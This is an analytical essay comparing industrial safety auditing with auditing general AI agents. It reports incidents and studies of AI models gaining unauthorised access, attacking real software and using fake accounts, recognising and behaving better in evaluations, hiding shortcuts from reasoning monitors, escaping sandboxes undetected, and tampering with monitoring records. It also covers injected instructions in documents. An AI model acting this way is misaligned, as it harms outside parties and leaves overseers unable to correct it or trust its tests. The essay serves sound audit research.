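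AI companies mostly investigate themselves. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. Such accounts can be useful, as in the DNS case, where OpenAI included the times that show where the delay was. But readers can't calculate a rate of misbehaviour from 19 cases without the number of agent runs, and OpenAI decides which cases to include.

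Outside testers can provide evidence for an audit. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions during its cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. That 21% rate comes from a hacking exercise with internet access and the usual cyber safeguards switched off, so it can't be applied to ordinary use.

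Anthropic's search of its own records shows how easily a company can miss an incident. In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which that scan had missed. Staff came across the transcripts in August while assembling material for an outside review by METR. Anthropic notified everyone affected and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed.

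The wider scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but recovering four known cases is a weak test. Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like, and a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic could test the scan more rigorously by hiding 300 realistic invented incidents among the transcripts. If the scan caught all of them, the miss rate would be below 1% with about 95% confidence by the rule of three, at least for the kinds of incidents invented.

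Companies also need a common scale, because "incident" can mean anything from a blocked command to a break-in. METR plots cases by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and by how deceptive it was. The petroleum scale has no equivalent for deception, because equipment failures such as valve leaks don't involve it. Deception also threatens the records that disclosure depends on. Rein considers current models relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour, and recommends treating the systems that record and display their actions as critical to security. In a plant, the equivalent would be to deny the controller access to the level recorder.

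### General models in the control room

A language model used in a plant is subject to the plant's rules. The December 2025 guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners advises against using such models for safety decisions. An engineer would struggle to defend an estimate of how likely a language model is to fail as a protection layer, because its answer can change when a question is reworded and nobody can list all the questions in advance.

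The agencies accept that plants may use AI, but advise them to keep people responsible for decisions and make sure the process can continue safely if the AI fails. They also favour having the control system send data out to the AI, so that the AI needs no permanent connection back in. This resembles an output limit enforced outside the policy, because the model can't move the valves itself and can do harm only if an operator acts on its advice.

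Vendors are selling products for that advisory role. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant forecasts process problems for control-room staff, who decide what to do. In a pilot at a TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, which Honeywell announced in 2025, the assistant warned of events an average of 12 minutes ahead. That much notice can be very useful to an operator who would otherwise have to respond to an alarm at once. But some warnings may have been much shorter than the average, and a buyer also needs to know how many forecasts were false and how many events the assistant failed to forecast.

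A forecasting tool like this has fixed inputs, so a HAZOP can cover it with the usual guide words. A HAZOP of an assistant that reads maintenance logs, manuals and shift notes needs additional guide words, such as "outdated", "contradictory" and "malicious". "Malicious" is necessary because a language model may follow instructions that an outsider has written into a document. For each deviation, the team would add a text with that flaw to the plant's training simulator, have the assistant give advice based on it, and record whether the operator follows the bad advice and which safeguard then stops the process.

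## Auditing practices that lose their force with general AI systems

Some auditing practices depend on conditions that an industrial plant supplies, and they weaken or stop working without them. For example, a refinery can test a language-model assistant with misleading shift notes because the assistant's surroundings stay the same. The column's valves don't change from day to day, the safety trips run on separate wiring, and an engineer can judge the result by pressure and temperature. An agent doing open-ended work on the internet has little of this.

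| Condition in a plant | Practice that depends on it | Difference with a general system |
|---|---|---|
| A few measured variables are enough to state the safety property | Formal proof | One of degree for narrow tasks, of kind for "harm" |
| Physics provides an independent check on explanations | Testing explanations against known causes | Mostly one of degree |
| The controller behaves the same in tests and in use | Test records and staged handover | One of kind |
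| The auditor produces the explanation, not the model | Attribution and input sweeps | One of kind for written reasoning |
| The controller can't reach the safeguards, and the plant has a safe state | Interlocks, trips and fallback controllers | One of degree for containment, of kind for actions nobody can undo |

### A safety property in one line

The upper limit for the compressed-air system fits in one line:

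p(t) ≤ 8 bar at every time t

A gauge measures the pressure p in bar, a unit with an agreed definition. An auditor who wants to prove that an agent never harms anyone has no gauge for harm, and whether an action causes harm can depend on facts the agent never receives. For example, advice to take ibuprofen for a headache is harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with failing kidneys.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers of powerful general systems should still have to provide quantitative guarantees. Their first reason is that testing can reveal dangerous behaviour but can't show that none is left. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better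 theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridges are a somewhat favourable comparison, because engineers can measure the loads on a bridge in tonnes, as they can in a plant.

Their proposal has three parts. A world model predicts what the AI's outputs will do, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The proof about the two-neuron heater has the same structure. Its world model is the equation for how a kilowatt warms the tank, and its specification is that the tank never overheats.

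Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0 (none at all) to level 7 (everything people might want, in every context). The pressure limit belongs at level 3, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. A hand-written definition of harm would be at level 6 or above. Level 4 is a compromise in which people write the main rule in logic and a neural network classifies which real situations count as harm. The proof would show that the agent never does anything the network classifies as harmful. If the network relies on something irrelevant, as the product inspection model relied on image noise, people can still get hurt even if the proof is valid.

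They acknowledge that although writing specifications is routine in controller design, a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the model *believes* to be harmful avoids the need for such a detailed world model, but it requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network.

Verification also requires defining the possible inputs. An engineer can give a verifier a range for each tray temperature, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that for most networks, nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs they will meet in operation. The common workaround is to cover a small region around each training example. This helps little with an agent that reads email, because an attacker can write a message unlike anything in the training data.

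Critics can also object that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies, some stronger than others.

A world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.0001, this lower bound is 95% for the 480 steps in a column controller's day, but 37% for an agent's task of 10,000 steps. In a plant, engineers can estimate ε by comparing each prediction with the next reading. An agent that negotiates with strangers or publishes software gets no such reading for many of the outcomes that matter, so engineers would have to guess ε.

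The second reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. But a guarantee needs a model that is accurate along every possible path, not just the one a plan follows. The AI's own model might also exist only as weights that nobody can interpret.

Their third and strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, even for systems where a proof isn't feasible.

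People are especially hard to represent in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, much as the rover proof allowed for the worst permitted sensor error. This method is sound but may be far too cautious, because hardly any useful answer is provably safe if the set includes misusing whatever the AI system writes.

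The most practical part of the proposal is that the verifier can examine an AI's output instead of the AI. An engineer who has a language model write a valve-control program can verify the program and ignore the model's billions of weights. This works where the output has a precise meaning, such as code, a circuit or a schedule.

Measurable progress since 2024 has been on small networks and simple equations, where verifying one second of aircraft motion can still take two hours. In a June 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues still describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. Their case studies cover systems much narrower than a general agent. A robotic arm for removing space debris had 20 written requirements, including one on avoiding collisions. In a simulated warehouse, a monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a person. These tasks differ from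 controlling a plant in degree, with more variables and messier sensors. Defining "harm" is a different kind of problem because people don't agree on what a correct formula would be.

### Physics as an answer key

An engineer can calculate from a bearing's geometry how often a defect should cause an impact, and check an explanation of a bearing-fault model against the result. A plant controller's inputs also have names and units before training starts, but the features inside a language model are named after training, when researchers or another model examine the passages that activate a feature and suggest a description.

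The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's published results on test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal readouts linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

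To turn 43% into a true rate, an auditor would need the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge flags 90% of the transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice. The true rate is then 41% if the judge also wrongly flags 10% of the other transcripts, but 22% if it wrongly flags 30% of them. Nobody can measure these error rates on ordinary transcripts, because the model's real reasons are unknown. The rise from earlier models is more informative than the level, provided the judge makes the same mistakes with each model.

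Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study of the July incident in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people's software during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In simulated replications, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An engineer whose two level transmitters disagree can check the tank with a dipstick, but an investigator has no equivalent way to check what a model believes when the signs conflict.

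The best way to test a label for part of a network's activity is to change that activity and measure the effect. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research did this for models' awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that suppressing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. This causal evidence is much better than a label alone. It shows that the activity the researchers changed affects conduct, but not that the label is right, because the activity might also represent caution, or text that looks artificial in some way.

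An auditor could distinguish these possibilities by testing the feature on genuine requests that look artificial and on tests that look ordinary. If the feature tracks how artificial a case looks, it will be active on the first set and inactive on the second. Changing unrelated features by the same amount would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network in any way.

An interpretability readout that points to deception in a language model gives investigators a lead they can follow up in the records. A clean set of readouts is only weak evidence that the model isn't deceptive, since researchers can't yet label most of what goes on inside these models, or even inside the forecasting model that Mishra studied. Audits of models with planted objectives let researchers check their findings against known flaws, but only the kinds of flaws that somebody thought to plant.

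Industrial plants have part of this problem too. Engine wear, for example, shows up in several sensors at once, but an engineer can at least measure the wear.

### The same behaviour in tests and in use

If a system completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of runs. This bound applies to ordinary use only if the system behaves there as it did in the tests. That is nearly guaranteed for a PID controller because its formula depends only on the error, so a simulated error of two degrees has the same effect as a real one.

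It is doubtful that recent language models behave the same way in an audit as they do in use. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This result comes from one set of tests, and considering a possibility is different from believing it or acting on it. The 96% measures how often the thought occurred. It is also an upper limit on how often the thought could have changed the model's behavior, unless the model sometimes had the thought without showing any sign of it.

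Suppose, as an extreme case with invented numbers, that an agent misbehaves in 2% of ordinary runs but recognises 96% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Misbehaviour then appears in 0.04 × 2% = 0.08% of test runs. There is a 45% chance that 1,000 tests reveal no misbehaviour, in which case the auditor would report a rate below 0.3% for an agent whose real rate is 2%. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.08% more precisely.

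Nobody knows how far real models are from this extreme. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction. Hobbhahn's experiments suggest that awareness makes models behave better, which is the dangerous direction for an auditor. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news account of the July incident, reports that UK AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models did better. The cause could be improved training or awareness of the evaluation. An outside auditor with a table of pass rates has little chance of settling the question if two organisations with this much access can't.

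A model's written output doesn't reliably show whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites UK AISI's testing of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. To an auditor who measured only disclosure, that drop would look like progress.

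A model's belief that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, the test designer had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. This false statement contributed to the harm. A model that attacks a real computer because it believes the computer is simulated is dangerous for a different reason from one that hides its intentions.

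Industrial policies also exploit their tests. The Darmstadt policy earned a better simulated reward with short runs that wear out engines, and a policy trained in a noise-free simulator could depend on the absence of noise. Language models behave very similarly. In one cyber evaluation that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model cheated so persistently that it set off a security alert at UK AISI. However, an industrial policy has no information about being in a test and gains nothing by looking good to an auditor, whereas language models train on text that describes evaluations, and often against automatic graders. Hobbhahn describes models that search for grading scripts during tests and reason about what the grader wants. He puts test awareness at 1–2% in an early-2025 Claude model and at 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning.

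Engineers can build even a simple controller to distinguish tests from normal use. In 2015, US regulators found that Volkswagen's diesel engine software recognised emissions tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. The regulators' laboratory results were accurate but nearly useless for predicting emissions in normal driving. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road.

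Evidence from actual use is also the natural remedy for AI agents, but it is available only after the risk has begun. Auditors can get some of this evidence earlier by replaying real tasks in a sealed copy of the real environment, so that the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested, or by suppressing the internal signs that it is aware of the test and comparing the results. The second method requires access to the network's internals. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators should get this access, because otherwise governments may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control.

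Bad test results keep more of their value as evidence than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their experiments support this because Mythos 5 used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. A model that reaches this conclusion through invalid reasoning in a test may also reach it outside one, where the people affected are real.

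### Explanations the model does not shape

SHAP scores can mislead, but the auditor calculates them, and the compressed-air policy had no influence on the method. For language models, the most convenient explanation is the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. The network under audit produces this text, so anything that changes the network can also change the explanation.

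Google discovered by accident how easily this happens when, in one training run, it penalized a model's written reasoning for taking shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A safety team that counted the shortcuts the model admitted would have recorded a large improvement after the penalty. But a monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned, and no others, would have missed about one in nine before the penalty and more than one in three afterwards. The penalty may have reduced shortcuts somewhat, but it also made them harder to detect. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

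A plant could make the same mistake only if a developer deliberately rewarded the controller's explanations, which no engineer needs to do. If the reward included a term for tidy SHAP charts, for example, training would favour policies with tidy charts, whether or not they controlled the pressure well. AI companies have a much stronger incentive to train on a model's reasoning, because customers may see it. Training on final answers can also affect the text that precedes them.

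In May, UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) warned that AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Its December follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), gives several of the measurements.

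A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has nothing to read when the model solves a problem without writing anything down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model tested. The limit may be different for other tasks, such as planning a break-in.

Another test asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The findings include no estimate of how often models do this without being asked. In its own tests, OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

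If the reasoning becomes less useful, monitors have to rely on actions. UK AISI tested this with simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

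The best evidence against the pessimists is that the most complex escapes were also the easiest to detect and that models have difficulty controlling long reasoning. Monitoring may therefore work best on the elaborate plans that people fear most. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to alter their own records and weaken monitoring, but that their written reasoning stayed transparent in those cases, and that METR found no evidence of successful tampering with the reasoning. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

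Internal readouts have an advantage over written reasoning because models aren't normally trained on them. That advantage would disappear if a developer started to penalise what the readouts show. This is rarely a concern with a plant controller, but an auditor of a general AI system should ask the developer which signals have influenced training, directly or through the choice of which version to keep, and rely most on those that haven't.

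### Safeguards out of reach, and a safe state

A column's high-level trip has its own sensor and valve, and the learned policy isn't connected to either. When the trip acts, the feed stops and the column becomes safer within minutes. General agents often have neither an independent shutoff nor a way of stopping that quickly makes the situation safer.

An agent that can write and run code may be able to reach the software that confines it, monitors it or records its actions. In some of OpenAI's 2026 incidents, agents interfered with monitoring and gained access they were not supposed to have. Human error can also remove a barrier, as it did in Anthropic's misconfigured tests. Connecting a supposedly isolated network to the internet is like bypassing a safety trip for maintenance and forgetting to restore it. Plants use permits and daily checks to control bypasses, and test environments need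 the same.

Isolation can also fail between agents. METR's August investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages, although the company meant to keep them separate, and that about 700 joined the attack. If each agent had a 1 in 100 chance of joining, independent of the others, we would expect about 12 to join. The messages, or something else the agents had in common, must have linked their behaviour.

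Copies of one model share all their weights, and therefore their flaws. According to Taylor and colleagues, companies now commonly use a language model to monitor an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. If the monitor is a copy or close relative of the agent, a document that misleads the agent may also mislead the monitor. A layer-of-protection analysis would give the monitor little or no credit for protecting against such failures. Industrial equipment has the same problem to a lesser degree, since identical transmitters from one manufacturer can share a fault.

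Containment can also improve. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring of runs and a review of how it designs its tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) gives the principle behind the changes, which is that test environments must prevent harm by models "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Industrial plants have trips for the same reason. Tests with a clear boundary can meet this requirement.

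It is much harder to give an agent a safe state. One of the case studies that Farrell and colleagues collected is a drone that inspects underground mines. If it loses its signal, it retraces its path and lands. Stopping a software agent is easier than landing a drone, since an operator only has to end the process. But the agent's earlier actions stay in the world. In the July incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Ending the run would not withdraw the code or delete the accounts. (The attempt failed, and UK AISI reports no real-world harm.)

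Industrial plants, like general AI agents, can take actions that nobody can undo, such as opening a relief valve to the air, but plant engineers know in advance which few actions these are. For a general agent, the same command to send a message may be trivial or irreversible, depending on the content and the recipient. Stopping a plant is also risky, because the next startup is more dangerous than normal running. Stopping agents may be unsafe too if a company comes to depend on them for its own security monitoring.

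### Plant-like conditions for a narrow agent

Many agents don't need open-ended access. A factory that wants an agent to order spare parts could let it read stock levels and choose from 300 approved parts and 20 suppliers. The purchasing system, which the agent can't modify, would reject any order above €2,000 and cap total spending at €10,000 a day. Orders would wait an hour before going out, and the log would be kept on a server the agent can't write to.

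This restores much of what the plant supplies:

- The property has one line again. Total spending on any day is at most €10,000, and ordinary code enforces it without any proof about the model.
- Test awareness matters less, because the limit applies whether or not the agent thinks anyone is watching.
- The agent's stated reasons matter less too, since the purchasing system ignores them.
- The hour's delay provides a safe state. A person who stops the agent can cancel everything still waiting.

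A HAZOP team could analyse this agent, and a layer-of-protection analysis could at least bound the financial loss. Despite the limits, a misleading document could cause €10,000 of useless orders or lead the agent not to order a part that a safety system needs. The team would have to treat the missed order as a separate hazard and keep safety-system parts on their own reordering rule.

The same approach works for an agent that proposes setpoints, drafts maintenance plans or writes programs that a verifier can check. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly observe that task-specific services often allow a definition of safety that fits their context. But the agent loses the flexibility that makes a general system attractive, and some jobs require that flexibility. An agent that does AI research inside the company that built it, for example, needs broad access to code, computers and other models,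 and it may work on the monitoring software that is supposed to contain it.
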